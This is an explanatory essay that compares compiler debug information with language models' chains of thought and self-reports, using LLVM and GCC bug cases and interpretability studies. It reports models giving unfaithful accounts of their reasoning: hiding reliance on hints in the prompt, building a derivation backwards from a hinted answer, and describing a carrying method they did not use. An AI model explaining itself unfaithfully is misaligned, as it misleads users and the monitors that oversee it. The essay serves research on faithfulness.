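# Can explanations of optimised computation stay faithful? Compiler debug information and language-model explanations

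## Two kinds of explanation produced beside a computation

An optimising compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into machine code that runs fast or takes up little space. It can also emit debug information, data that relates the machine code's instructions and storage to the lines and variables of the source. Software developers use this data to find faults in programs. A language model responds to text with text, and it often gives an account of how it reached its answers alongside the answers themselves. Users, researchers and monitoring software use this account to judge whether an answer is well supported.

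Compiler debug information and a language model's explanation can each be wrong even when the result they accompany is right. In both cases, the process that improves the result does little to make the explanation accurate. This parallel is an inference from two separate literatures, and it holds only in part.

### From source lines to machine instructions

The C function below takes the width and height of a sheet of paper, subtracts a margin from the width and returns the remaining area.

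```c
1  int area(int w, int h) {
2      int margin = 2;
3      int inner = w - margin;
4      return inner * h;
5  }
```

Without optimisation, a compiler translates this almost line by line. It reserves a place in memory for each of the four variables, stores 2 in the place for `margin`, subtracts, stores the difference in the place for `inner`, and multiplies. Such a build is easy to follow in a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program, because every statement has its own instructions and every variable stays in one place.

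With optimisation the function can shrink to three instructions on an ordinary PC processor. The values of `w` and `h` arrive in two registers, small storage cells inside the processor, with the names `edi` and `esi`. The result leaves in a third register, `eax`. (`rdi` is the wider form of `edi`.)

| Offset (bytes) | Instruction | Effect | Source line | `margin` | `inner` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
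| 0 | `lea eax, [rdi-2]` | puts `w` − 2 in `eax` | 3 | the constant 2 | no value yet |
| 3 | `imul eax, esi` | multiplies `eax` by `h` | 4 | the constant 2 | in `eax` |
| 6 | `ret` | returns to the caller | 5 | the constant 2 | `edi` − 2 |

The three columns on the left describe the program, and the three on the right are the explanation, which the processor never reads. Line 2 has no instruction, and no register or memory cell ever holds `margin`.

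Compilers for Unix-like systems usually write the explanation in the DWARF format, which Brian Russell developed at Bell Labs in 1988, according to *Introduction to the DWARF Debugging Format* (Eager, 2012). DWARF describes a program as a tree of entries. The entry for a source file has an entry below it for each function, and each function's entry has entries below it for its variables, which refer to other entries for their types.

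The source-line column above corresponds to DWARF's line table, which maps the address of each instruction to a file, a line and sometimes a column. Extra fields mark details such as the start of a statement. The full table would be huge, so compilers store it as a short sequence of commands that the debugger uses to rebuild the rows. In Eager's example, thirteen rows for a string-copying function take 31 bytes.

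The last two columns correspond to variable locations. In the simplest cases, a location is a fixed memory address, a register, or a fixed distance from a reference point in the current function call's block of memory. *Source-Level Debugging of Compiler-Optimised Code* (Kell and Stinnett, 2024) explains that optimised code needs more, because a variable may move between registers and memory as the function runs. The record therefore has to give a location for each range of instructions. It may also give a formula in place of a location, and DWARF's language for such formulas can express any computation.

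Suppose a developer calls `area(10, 3)` and pauses execution just before the `ret` instruction. The debugger reads the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, finds that address in the line table and displays line 5. When the developer asks for `inner`, the debugger finds the entry for the function containing this address, then the entry for `inner` under it, and then the location that applies at offset 6. It evaluates `edi` − 2, reads the result as a signed integer and prints 8.

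If the compiler had extended the older record, "in `eax`", past the multiplication, the debugger would print 24, because `eax` holds the product by then. If the compiler had recorded no location, the debugger would report that the variable is unavailable. Stinnett and Kell (2024), in *Accurate coverage metrics for compiler-generated debugging information*, list the same outcomes for a loop that adds up numbers: the right value, a notice such as "optimised out", or garbage. `area` returns 24 to its caller whatever the debugger shows.

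### What a compiler has to preserve

The C language defines what a program means through an abstract machine, an imaginary computer that carries out each statement as written. Oracle's C documentation describes the "as if" rule as a general licence for compilers to depart from the abstract machine, provided that the behaviour of a valid program stays the same. Behaviour means roughly what can be observed from outside the program, such as the final contents of files and the text exchanged with a user. The three-instruction version of `area` meets this standard because no caller can detect that it never stores 2.

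So the contract covers inputs and outputs but not the steps between them. Kell and Stinnett point out that this is true even of a verified compiler, which comes with a mathematical proof that its machine code preserves the behaviour of the source. Developers use debuggers to see a program's intermediate states, but such a compiler need not keep any correspondence between those of the source and those of the machine code.

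Debug information is supposed to supply the missing correspondence. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project, guarantees that a developer can always read the source-level state of a program accurately, whichever optimisations have run, but this is better read as a goal. Kell and Stinnett describe the practice as best effort, with records that are always incomplete and sometimes incorrect. *Debug Information Validation for Optimized Code* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2020) shows cases in which two leading compilers, GCC and LLVM's Clang, generated correct machine code but false debug information.

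Part of the reason is that compiler developers give the code priority over the debug information. They treat it as a bug if requesting debug information changes the machine code, so the debug information must accommodate whatever the optimiser does and may never restrict it. Each optimisation pass, a step that rewrites the program to make it faster or smaller, must also update the debug information. Stinnett and Kell observe that this is extra work on top of producing fast and correct code, and that incentives do not favour it.

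Developers often avoid the problem by debugging an unoptimised build, which is the same source compiled without optimisation. But a crash report from a customer's computer describes the optimised program. A video game may be too slow to play without optimisation, and some faults, such as those that depend on the timing of parallel tasks, may appear only in the optimised version. Li and colleagues note that Mozilla built its Firefox browser for macOS with both heavy optimisation and debug information.

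### How a language model reaches an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from those of the layer below, and a token's new list can also depend on the lists for earlier tokens. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

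A language model's weights are set in training and stay fixed while the model answers. Its activations are the numbers its layers produce during a particular run. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) labels each activation state by its layer and its position in the text, so the states form a grid that grows by one column with every token. The computation takes place in the model's internals, which are the activations and the causal steps among them.

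Much reasoning can happen in this grid without appearing in words. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes experiments by Biran and colleagues on questions that need two facts in sequence. Early layers identified the intermediate item, and later layers used it to complete the inference. If asked for the capital of the country where the Nile reaches the sea, such a model would represent Egypt partway through its computation and print only "Cairo".

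The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can take this way. A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, loosens this limit because the model can write down an intermediate result and use that text as input to the next run through the layers. Pan and colleagues report that the gains are largest in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small or even negative in many other areas. The text usually consists of ordinary sentences in a sensible order, so it looks like an explanation whether or not it is one.

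A self-report is a model's statement about its own reasons, states or dispositions in response to a question such as "Why did you choose the second option?" or "Would you hide a mistake from a user?" The model generates this reply token by token, like all its other output, and no separate mechanism copies activations into words. A chain of thought comes before the answer, whereas a self-report about a finished answer comes too late to have influenced it.

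### What training scores

Training adjusts the weights to raise a score. In the first and longest phase, the score measures how well the model predicts the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. This teaches the model, among other things, what human explanations sound like. In later phases, people or programs score whole responses. For mathematics and programming, the usual method is outcome supervision, which checks the final answer or runs the code. When the answer is correct, training reinforces the internal steps and written words that came before it, including words that played no part in reaching it.

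Common training methods mostly score the answer, but developers can choose others. Process supervision scores each written step, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which it beat outcome supervision on mathematical reasoning. However, marking a step as valid mathematics does not show that the model's activations took that step. *Position* (2026) suggests targeting the explanation itself by training on the agreement between a model's stated reasons and its behaviour when a researcher changes the prompt. Such scores still use behaviour as evidence about the internals.

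### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the result, and completeness is how much it includes of what mattered to that result. A record that gives `inner` as 24 is unfaithful. If the record instead has no location for `inner`, it is incomplete but contains nothing false about `inner`.

Compiler researchers distinguish these two faults. Stinnett and Kell measure completeness and leave the correctness of the records to separate work. According to LLVM's documentation, a pass that removes a value the compiler cannot recover should end the old record, so that the debugger displays "optimized out" instead of a stale value. Developers then get less information but can rely on it more.

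The literature on language models tends to use one word for both. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) defines faithfulness as whether the stated reasoning reflects the model's actual computational process, so reasoning can be unfaithful because it is false or because it omits something. A common test, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) traces to Turpin and colleagues and to Chen and colleagues, places a hint in the prompt and looks for cases where the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Suppose the chain of thought in such a case gives a physical argument for the answer. If both the argument and the hint influenced the model, the text is true but incomplete. If the argument played no part, the text is also false. The test does not distinguish these cases, because the hint goes unmentioned in both and the text can be identical.

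Judging completeness also requires a standard for what an explanation should include. Stinnett and Kell imagine an ideal compiler that describes a variable at every point where it has a value. Existing tools would score this compiler at 56% for a variable that has a value during only 63 of the 112 bytes of instructions in the surrounding function, because they count all 112. Counting source lines from the variable's first assignment gives 8 out of 8. There is no agreed list of everything that mattered to a language model's answer, so nobody can compute a comparable percentage. A chain of thought also normally has no marker like "optimized out" to show where an influence is missing.

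Researchers also disagree about how to test whether a chain of thought is faithful. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) contrasts a definition based on consistent steps with a stronger one based on what happens when an experimenter alters a step. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines whether the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the chain of thought or bypasses it.

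### The two cases side by side

| | Compiled program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What is optimised | Speed and size of the machine code, with input and output behaviour held fixed | Scores in training, mostly for predicted text and final answers |
| What explains it | Debug information: line table, variable locations and types | Chain of thought and self-reports |
| Who reads the explanation | Developers, through debuggers, profilers and crash reports | Users, developers, researchers and monitoring software |
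| What happens when it is wrong | A developer sees a missing or false line or value; the program's output stays the same | A reader credits the answer to the wrong cause, or a monitor misses a bad one; the answer may still be right |

The parallel in the table has limits, and two of them affect almost every attempt to carry a method from compilers to models.

A compiler translates a source program that someone has already written. If the debug record for `inner` is in doubt, it can be checked against the source line `inner = w - margin`, which an unoptimised build will execute to give 8. Nobody wrote the steps by which a language model answers a question. Training produced its weights, and its chain of thought is not a translation of an earlier text. A claim such as "I ruled out the second option because of the date" can therefore be confirmed only from the model's behaviour or internals.

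This difference also changes what faithfulness means. A debugger that prints `margin` as 2 describes the source program, even though the processor never stored that value. Kell and Stinnett argue that no single view can be fully faithful to both the source program and the machine code. A language model's explanation can be judged only against the computation that ran.

The other difference is that a chain of thought can take part in the computation, while debug information does not. Removing the debug information from a finished program leaves its instructions unchanged. According to LLVM's documentation, the internal records that track variables have no effect on the generated code. Some compilers do, however, use debug information from one build to interpret performance measurements that guide the next. In a language model, every written token becomes input for the tokens after it, so a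 chain of thought may hold an intermediate result that the answer needs. How often it does is an empirical question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Levy and colleagues, who regard the chain of thought as externalised computational state more than as communication, and Boppana and colleagues, who found models that kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A researcher can test whether the answer depends on the written steps by altering them and checking whether the answer changes. Altering the debug information of `area` would not change its return value of 24.

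## How compiler optimisation loses and falsifies debug information

A compiler rewrites a program many times while translating it to machine code, and any of these rewrites can put the debug information out of date. *GCC gOlogy* (Oliva, 2019), a study of how GCC's optimisations affect debugging, reports that GCC 8 has well over a hundred separate optimisation switches.

The passes work on an intermediate form of the program, between source and machine code. In LLVM's version, each instruction carries a source location, made up of a line and the function or block around it. Variable records sit among the instructions, and each one gives a variable's value from that point until the next record for the same variable. The value may be a constant, the result of an instruction or a formula. If a pass removes a record or fails to add one, the debugger may go on showing the value from the previous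 record instead of showing no value.

### Deleting, moving, merging and folding

Compiler writers call an assignment dead if the program never reads the value it stores. Kell and Stinnett point out that the word is misleading, because a developer using a debugger may still want to read that value. In their sample function, line 3 sets `i` to 0 and line 5 overwrites it before anything has used the 0. The optimiser can delete the assignment on line 3 and the debugger can still show the correct value, as long as the debug information gives `i` the constant value 0 from line 3 to line 5.

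Deleting a loop can also leave debug information missing or wrong. LLVM's *[indvars] Missing variables at Og* (2024) describes a loop that only counts `Index` from 27 up to 777. LLVM removed the loop and should have recorded the final value of `Index` as 777, but the debugger had no information about `Index`. In GCC bug 89463, which Li and colleagues describe, an empty loop counts `i` from 0 to 6. GCC removed the loop but kept the constant from before it, so the debugger printed 0 instead of 6.

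Compilers also move instructions, often so that a result is ready when another instruction needs it. Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux, gives the example of `a = b + c`, followed by `d = e * f` and then `g = d + a`. The compiler may compute `d` before `a`. If it does, a developer who pauses the program just after the line for `d` sees the new value of `d` but the old value of `a`.

Suppose a compiler pass moves the instruction that computes `a` to a later part of the program. Until that instruction runs, the debug record for `a` should give the formula `b + c` or mark `a` as unavailable. If the pass leaves the record unchanged in its original place, the record refers to a result that does not exist yet. If the pass only moves the record along with the instruction, the previous record for `a` still applies until that point. According to LLVM's *[DebugInfo][InstCombine] Prefer to salvage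 debuginfo over sinking it*, one LLVM pass writes the formula if it can. Otherwise, it puts an "unavailable" record in the original place, which ends the earlier one.

A pass can also move the wrong record. LLVM's test case *instcombine sink latest assignment* covers a deleted loop that leaves two records for its counter, the first giving a value and the second giving that value minus one. Suppose the counter goes from 5 to 4. If the pass moves the record for 5 past the record for 4, the debugger shows 5 instead of 4 from then on.

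Merging mainly damages line numbers. Suppose both branches of an `if` statement end in `++x`, on line 10 in one branch and line 14 in the other. The compiler can replace them with a single copy after the branches join. If it labels this copy "line 10", a developer whose program took the other branch will see it appear to stop on a line that never ran. Kell and Stinnett observe that the `if` condition would determine which line applies, if its value still exists. But DWARF's line table is indexed by instruction address alone, so it cannot express "line 10 if the condition was true, otherwise line 14", although DWARF has allowed this kind of computation for variables since 2005.

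The last kind of damage occurs when a compiler folds several steps into one, such as turning three `x++` statements into `x += 3`. If `x` starts at 10, the source program sets it to 11, 12 and then 13, while the compiled program changes it directly from 10 to 13. The intermediate values are easy to work out, but DWARF can't record when `x` holds them, because it ties each variable location to a range of instruction addresses and no instructions remain between the three statements. GCC can emit an extension called location views, which numbers the source steps that share an address, but Oliva knew of no debugger that supported it in 2019.

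A debugger cannot undo some folds by arithmetic. Kell and Stinnett mention `if (x % 2) x--;`, which lowers an odd number by one. A compiler can replace it with a single operation that clears the last binary digit of `x`. A result of 6 could have come from 6 or 7, so unless the old `x` is still stored somewhere, a debugger cannot determine whether `x--` would have run.

### Hennessy's noncurrent variables

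John Hennessy analysed misleading values of this kind in "Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code" (1982). "A Further Note on Hennessy's 'Symbolic Debugging of Optimized Code'" (Copperman and McDowell, 1992) explains his terms. A variable is current at a point in the optimised program if it has the same value there as at the corresponding point in the unoptimised program, and noncurrent otherwise. A debugger can mislead the developer by showing a noncurrent variable's value, even if it reads that value from the right place in memory.

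Hennessy's example has four assignments, which the optimiser reduces to three:

| Unoptimised | Optimised |
|---|---|
| `F := D` | `D := B` |
| `A := B + C` | `A := B + C` |
| `D := B` | `F := E` |
| `F := E` | |

The optimiser deleted `F := D`, because `F := E` overwrites `F` before anything reads it, and it moved `D := B` to the front. Suppose `B` is 5, `D` is 2 and `F` is 0 at the start, and the developer stops the program just before `A := B + C`. The unoptimised program has 2 in both `D` and `F`. The optimised program has 5 in `D` and 0 in `F`.

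Hennessy's method sorts such variables into two sets. It puts `F` in the roll-forward set, because an assignment that should have happened has not, and `D` in the roll-back set, because its assignment happened too early. The debugger can then warn the developer and sometimes compute the expected value. To compute either variable's expected value here, it would need the original value of `D`, but the optimised program has already overwritten that 2 with 5. Unless a copy survives elsewhere, the debugger can only warn the developer.

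Wall, Srivastava and Templin published corrections to Hennessy's algorithms in 1985. Copperman and McDowell then showed that Hennessy had relied on compilers making at most one assignment to a variable within a basic block (a stretch of instructions with no jumps into or out of its middle). Compilers of his time did this, but later ones kept variables in registers and often assigned to them several times within a block.

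Copperman and McDowell added a statement to the example that uses `F` early on, so the compiler has to keep the first assignment. `F` is then correct at the stopping point, but the algorithm still reports it as noncurrent. When they adjusted the algorithm to allow for several live assignments, it reported a misleading value as current in another variant of the example. A method for finding bad values can therefore go out of date when compilers change.

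### LLVM bug 43893

Li and colleagues work through a bug in which Clang 9 produced a noncurrent value from a program of seven lines. The program declares two global variables, `a` and `b`, which start at zero, and its main function has four statements:

| Line | Statement | Effect in the source program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | `int c = --a;` | lowers `a` from 0 to −1 and sets `c` to −1 as well |
| 4 | `int l = -8L;` | sets `l` to −8 |
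| 5 | `l = c;` | replaces the −8 in `l` with −1 |
| 6 | `c > (b = 0);` | stores 0 in `b`, compares `c` with 0 and discards the answer |

A developer who pauses at line 6 and asks for `l` should see −1. In the optimised build, the debugger printed −8.

Nothing in the program reads `l`, so the optimised version never stores it. The compiler can also remove the comparison on line 6, since nothing uses its result. `a` is a single byte and `c` is a 32-bit integer, so the program had to widen `a` to obtain `c`. Without the comparison, no instruction needs the wider value, so InstCombine, a pass that simplifies instructions, deleted the widening step.

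Two of the program's three variable records depended on this step. Kumar (2019), in *Wrong debug info generated at -O2 (-O0 is correct)*, repaired the fault and included a test with the same records:

| Source line | Record before the pass | Result of the faulty pass | Result after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `c` is the widened byte | no usable record | `c` is unavailable |
| 4 | `l` is −8 | `l` is −8 | `l` is −8 |
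| 5 | `l` is the widened byte | no usable record | `l` is unavailable |

In the faulty version, nothing ended the record from line 4, so the final debug information gave −8 as the value of `l` with no limit on where that value applied.

The compiled program was correct, leaving −1 in `a` and 0 in `b` as the source requires. Li and colleagues also note that the optimised executables print the right values if the source contains a print statement. Such a statement uses the variable, so the compiler has to compute it properly. The fault was visible only in a debugger, and someone using one would have had little reason to suspect it. `l` really was −8 one line earlier, so they would naturally conclude that line 5 did not run or that `c` was also −8.

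The original report exposes the error by comparing an optimised build with an unoptimised one. *Wrong debug info generated at -O2 (-O0 is correct)* (qrzhang, 2019), posted from the account of Li's co-author Qirun Zhang, gives a debugger session for each build of an almost identical program. (`-O2` is a common optimisation setting, and `-O0` turns optimisation off.) Both sessions stop at the same source line, which is 42 bytes into the unoptimised function and 7 bytes into the optimised one. The unoptimised session prints −1 and the optimised one prints −8.

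Kumar's repair followed four days later. Before InstCombine deletes a dead instruction, it now tries to rewrite the records that depend on that instruction, and marks any it cannot rewrite as unavailable. The debugger now reports `l` as optimised out, so the record is incomplete rather than unfaithful, in the previous section's terms.

But the program still computed the right answer, −1, as a byte and stored it in `a`. LLVM could not use this byte because its formulas for variable values had no working way to widen a number. LLVM's *[DebugInfo] Correctly handle salvaged casts and split fragments at ISel* (2019) added one in December, so a record could in principle recover −1 by widening the byte.

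The test for the bug needs a value that LLVM cannot recover, so that improvement affected it. The test file's history lists the December change after Kumar's repair (LLVM, 2019). In LLVM 21, the test (*pr43893.ll*) divides the widened number by 4 before assigning it to the variable, and the expected record is again "unavailable".

### Residual computation

A formula such as "widen this byte" is a small example of what Kell and Stinnett call residual computation, which is work that the optimiser removes from the program but keeps in the debug information so that the debugger can redo it. They argue for thinking of optimisation this way rather than as a loss. For example, if a program computes an error code only for its internal checks, and a build leaves those checks out, the optimiser can delete the error code too, but the debug information can still hold the formula for it.

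Their main example uses strength reduction, an optimisation that replaces an expensive operation with a cheaper one. Here is a simplified version of their loop, which combines the elements of an array of 4-byte integers:

```c
for (i = 2; i < 5; ++i)
    out ^= data[i];
```

To find `data[i]`, the machine has to multiply `i` by 4 and add the address at which the array starts. The compiler can avoid the multiplication with a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address:

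```c
for (p = &data[2]; p < &data[5]; ++p)
    out ^= *p;
```

The pointer starts at the address of element 2 and moves forward by 4 bytes each time. The index `i` no longer exists anywhere in the program. Yet `i` always equals the distance from the start of the array to the pointer, divided by 4. If the start of the array is in register `r1` and the pointer is in `r7`, the record for `i` can hold the formula (`r7` − `r1`) / 4. With an array that starts at address 1000, the debugger would compute these values:

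| Point in the loop | `r7` | (`r7` − 1000) / 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 1008 | 2 |
| Second pass | 1012 | 3 |
| Third pass | 1016 | 4 |
| Loop ends | 1020 | 5 |

These are the values that `i` takes in the source program. The developer can see `i` go from 2 to 5 even though the processor never does this counting, and the program runs no slower.

Sometimes the optimised program still contains the variable's value, so the pass can point the debug record at it without needing a formula. LLVM's *How to Update Debug Info*, a guide for people who write passes, gives an example in which a program widens a 16-bit number, keeps its last four binary digits and narrows the result again. The widening and narrowing don't affect the result, so the optimiser keeps only the middle step. For an input of 37, both versions produce 5. But the variable's record referred to the wider form of the 5, which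 the optimiser deleted. Unless the pass redirects the record to the remaining 5, the variable becomes unavailable even though its value still exists.

### When the inputs are gone

The formula for `i` works only while `r1` and `r7` hold the right numbers. Suppose the program no longer needs the array after the loop and puts 7 in `r1`. With `r7` still at 1020, the formula gives (1020 − 7) / 4, which a debugger would round down to 253. The record therefore has to end, or change, at the instruction that overwrites `r1`.

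Processors have few registers, so compilers reuse them as soon as they can. Oliva explains that in an optimised build, a variable may occupy a register only while the program needs it, and the developer cannot inspect it at other times. This is a common reason for the "optimized out" message, which can appear even when no optimisation pass has a bug.

Kell and Stinnett trace the problem through three lines of code:

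```c
21  t = f();
22  int i = t + 1;
23  for (i = x; ...)
```

Line 23 overwrites `i` before anything reads it, so the compiler deletes the addition on line 22. The debug record for `i` could hold the formula `t + 1`, but line 22 may have been the last use of `t`, so the compiler may discard `t` too. The debugger could try to recompute `t` from earlier values, and recompute those in turn if they are missing. This works if every missing value can be recomputed from values the program still stores. It fails if `f` read a character from the keyboard and nothing stored it, because the debugger cannot reproduce that input.

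A more powerful format would not help with this, because no formula can supply a missing input. The pass can either leave the variable without a record, so the developer loses information, or make the program keep `t`, which may slow it down. Kell and Stinnett propose avoiding this choice by having the debugger save such values before the program discards them, which requires attaching the debugger early enough.

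### Preserve, merge or drop a line

Source lines have no equivalent of a formula. LLVM's guide gives pass authors three main rules for an instruction's source location.

An instruction should keep its source location if it stays in its basic block, or if the compiler joins that block to an earlier one that always leads into it. When a pass replaces `x + x` with a shift of the binary digits, which also doubles the number, the shift takes the line of the addition. This preserve rule exists because developers need to set breakpoints on source lines, and crash reports and performance profiles would suffer badly if common optimisations removed these locations. The rule holds even when a pass reorders instructions within a block and makes the debugger jump back and forth between lines.

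Under the merge rule, a pass should combine the locations of the old instructions when a new instruction produces the results of more than one of them, as with the two `++x` statements. This may discard the line number, but it keeps an accurate record of the function or block that contains the code. Merged instructions often read or write memory and can crash the program, so knowing the right function is very useful when investigating a crash. Combining instructions doesn't always call for a merge. For example, if the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, the product no longer appears on its own, so the new instruction takes the line of the addition.

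In all other cases the pass should drop the location. For example, a compiler may replace an `if` statement with instructions that compute the results of both branches and then select one. If these instructions kept their lines, a developer stepping through them would see code from a branch the source program did not take, and a false condition could appear to be true. A compiler may also move an instruction above all three cases of a `switch` statement when only the first two contain it. A merged location would then make the program seem to visit that line even when it goes on to the third case.

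So the guide recommends a missing location over a misleading one wherever an instruction has no clear relationship to a source line. This seems right for debugging, because a developer who sees the wrong branch may spend hours on the wrong fault, while one who sees no line can look for other evidence. LLVM makes a similar argument about the labels that explain why a location is missing. A wrong label is much harder to detect than an absent location, which developers can find and fix.

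In practice, the preference can fail in two ways. First, the developer may not see a gap when a pass drops a location. By default, LLVM may carry the previous instruction's line forward, and it uses "line 0", which stands for no particular line, only if there is no previous line. Second, an optional setting keeps one of the original lines, chosen arbitrarily, when a pass merges instructions. This helps compilers that use performance profiles to decide what to optimise, since those profiles rely on distinct lines, but a developer who reads the same debug information may see a line that did not run.

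### Why the errors persist

The rules are written in English, and whoever writes a pass has to apply them by hand. LLVM's *[SelectionDAG] Salvage debuginfo when combining load and sext instrs* (2025), a patch from December 2025, handles one case, where the compiler combines loading a number from memory and widening it into a single step. It adds code to transfer the records of the old load and the old widening instruction separately, and to adjust the load's records for its original size. The patch came six years after the change that first let LLVM describe the widening of numbers.

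The same fault can occur in different parts of a compiler. stozer, in *[DebugInfo] Prevent invalid fragments at ISel from dropping debug info*, fixed it in a later stage of LLVM that splits large values between registers. If the compiler could not describe one of the pieces, it silently dropped the record for that piece, and the old value would "live past its expiry date". The fix again marked the piece as unavailable.

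Stenberg (2024), in *[LiveDebugVariables] Fix a DBG_VALUE reordering issue*, found another cause of stale values. In his example, two records set the halves of a variable to 1001 and 1002, and a third gives the whole variable a new value. LLVM could put the record for the whole variable before the one for 1002. A debugger would then combine part of the new value with the outdated 1002.

A formal specification would give compiler developers something to check their work against. Kell and Stinnett write that debug information has no strong criterion for correctness or completeness, and that "corners are often cut". They contrast the resulting faults with errors in machine code, which researchers usually find only after many hours of automated testing. In LLVM's guide, the section on handling variable records after deleting an instruction in the final, machine-level stages of compilation contains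 only the word "TODO".

Ordinary compiler tests rarely catch these faults, because they run the compiled program and check its output. Li and colleagues described their 2020 work as the first practical effort to test the debug information of optimising compilers, and it uncovered dozens of bugs. GCC bug 89463, the one that printed 0 instead of 6, appeared in version 7 and was still there in version 8.3.

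Tests that do check debug information can also check for the wrong thing. One LLVM test required that no variable record remain after the compiler deleted a particular instruction. Removing the record is harmless if the variable has no earlier one, but if it does, the debugger can show a wrong value, as it did when `l` read −8. Kumar's fix changed the test to require a record that marks the variable as unavailable.

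## How a model's explanation comes apart from its computation

When a debugger prints a wrong value, compiler developers can often trace the error to one optimisation pass and fix that pass. Nobody can trace a language model's false explanation to a line of code, because training adjusts all the weights together. Researchers have instead proposed more general causes, some based on studying models' internals and others on reasoning about how training works. Five causes recur in the literature. More than one may affect the same explanation, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

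### Parallel computation and sequential text

A model's layers can carry out several computations in parallel, which may stay separate until they combine to select the next token. Written reasoning lists steps in order, and readers tend to assume each step led to the next.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced parallel lines of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced part of the model with a more readable network of 30 million features, units that often respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number that ends in 5. For each prompt, they drew a graph of how these features influenced one another and the answer, then tested parts of the graph by strengthening or weakening the same features in Claude itself.

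In one example, researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also included a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so the step through Texas affected the answer.

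Suppose a user asks the model to explain this answer, and the explanation it gives is that Dallas is in Texas and the capital of Texas is Austin. Both statements match steps in the computation, but the explanation leaves out the shortcut. A reader might therefore expect the model to fail without the link between Dallas and Texas, even though the shortcut could still produce "Austin".

The order of a model's words can also mislead readers about the order in which it chose them. In one rhyming couplet, Claude followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude wrote the first word of the second line, and they influenced its choice of "like". When the researchers inserted features for a chosen final word in a sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning in only about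 half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some of it.

A model writes its chain of thought by the same process it uses to write a poem, so a conclusion could also come first and shape the steps that seem to lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude built a trigonometric derivation backwards from an answer given as a hint in the prompt.

Sometimes a reader can detect unwritten computation without special tools. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model calculating the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. The model writes that the third side is 16, but later adds the correct length, 13, and gets 30. Using 16 would have given 33. The 13 must have come from computation that the model didn't write in that step, perhaps recall of a memorised fact about this triangle.

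Sequential text can still describe parallel computation accurately. For example, a model could write, "I associated Dallas with Austin directly, and I also went through Texas." Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include only the causally important factors, not every feature, and to describe correctly how those factors relate. The difference between sequential text and parallel computation therefore explains omissions and a misleading order better than it explains why a model would describe a step it never took.

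### Learning to add and learning to explain addition

The best-known example of such a step comes from simple arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two main paths through its layers:

| Path | Features for the inputs | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate | a number near 36 plus a number near 60 | near 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | ends in 5 |

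Neither path gives the answer by itself. Claude combines the two results to produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in one word and, after it answered correctly, asked how it got there. Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The researchers also drew a graph for the answer in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the different prompt had not made Claude switch to the school method.

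Part of the reply is close to the truth, because Claude does get the final 5 by combining the 6 and the 9, using a memorised fact about numbers with those endings. But the graph contains no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits. The approximate path determines the size of the answer instead.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two different kinds of learning. Claude learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, in which people describe carrying. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights to make correct sums more likely. These adjustments produced a method different from the textbook one, and nothing in training required Claude's explanation to match it.

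A model's method can be very different from anything a person would describe. In another of the researchers' examples, the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A person asked to explain the date would probably say they remembered it or looked it up, and a model that had learned from such people might say the same.

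Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a corkscrew shape. A point on a helix can represent both a number's rough size and its position in a repeating cycle. The researchers propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which works much like turning the hand of a dial. On a dial with ten positions, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward 9 places stops at 5, the last digit of 15. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general addition module in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that also uses circular representations of numbers. Its introductory example is finding the month six months after August.

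These two studies examine how models add but do not test the models' explanations. If explanations come from imitation, models that add in quite different ways should all describe carrying, because they learned from similar textbooks. Imitation would also make explanations most accurate where a model happens to work as people do, as with the route through Texas, since a person would probably explain that answer in the same way.

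The main obstacle to a faithful explanation is probably training rather than missing data. The activations that produced "95" are still available in principle when Claude explains its sum, whereas a compiler that reuses a register may permanently erase the old value. But Claude would have to learn to use those activations in its explanation, and training it to predict human explanations of addition does little to teach this.

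Barez and colleagues classify the reply as incomplete because it leaves out the memorised shortcuts, and they describe this type of failure as "lossy, not false". That description seems too generous, because the reply also mentions carrying the 1, a step with no match in the computation.

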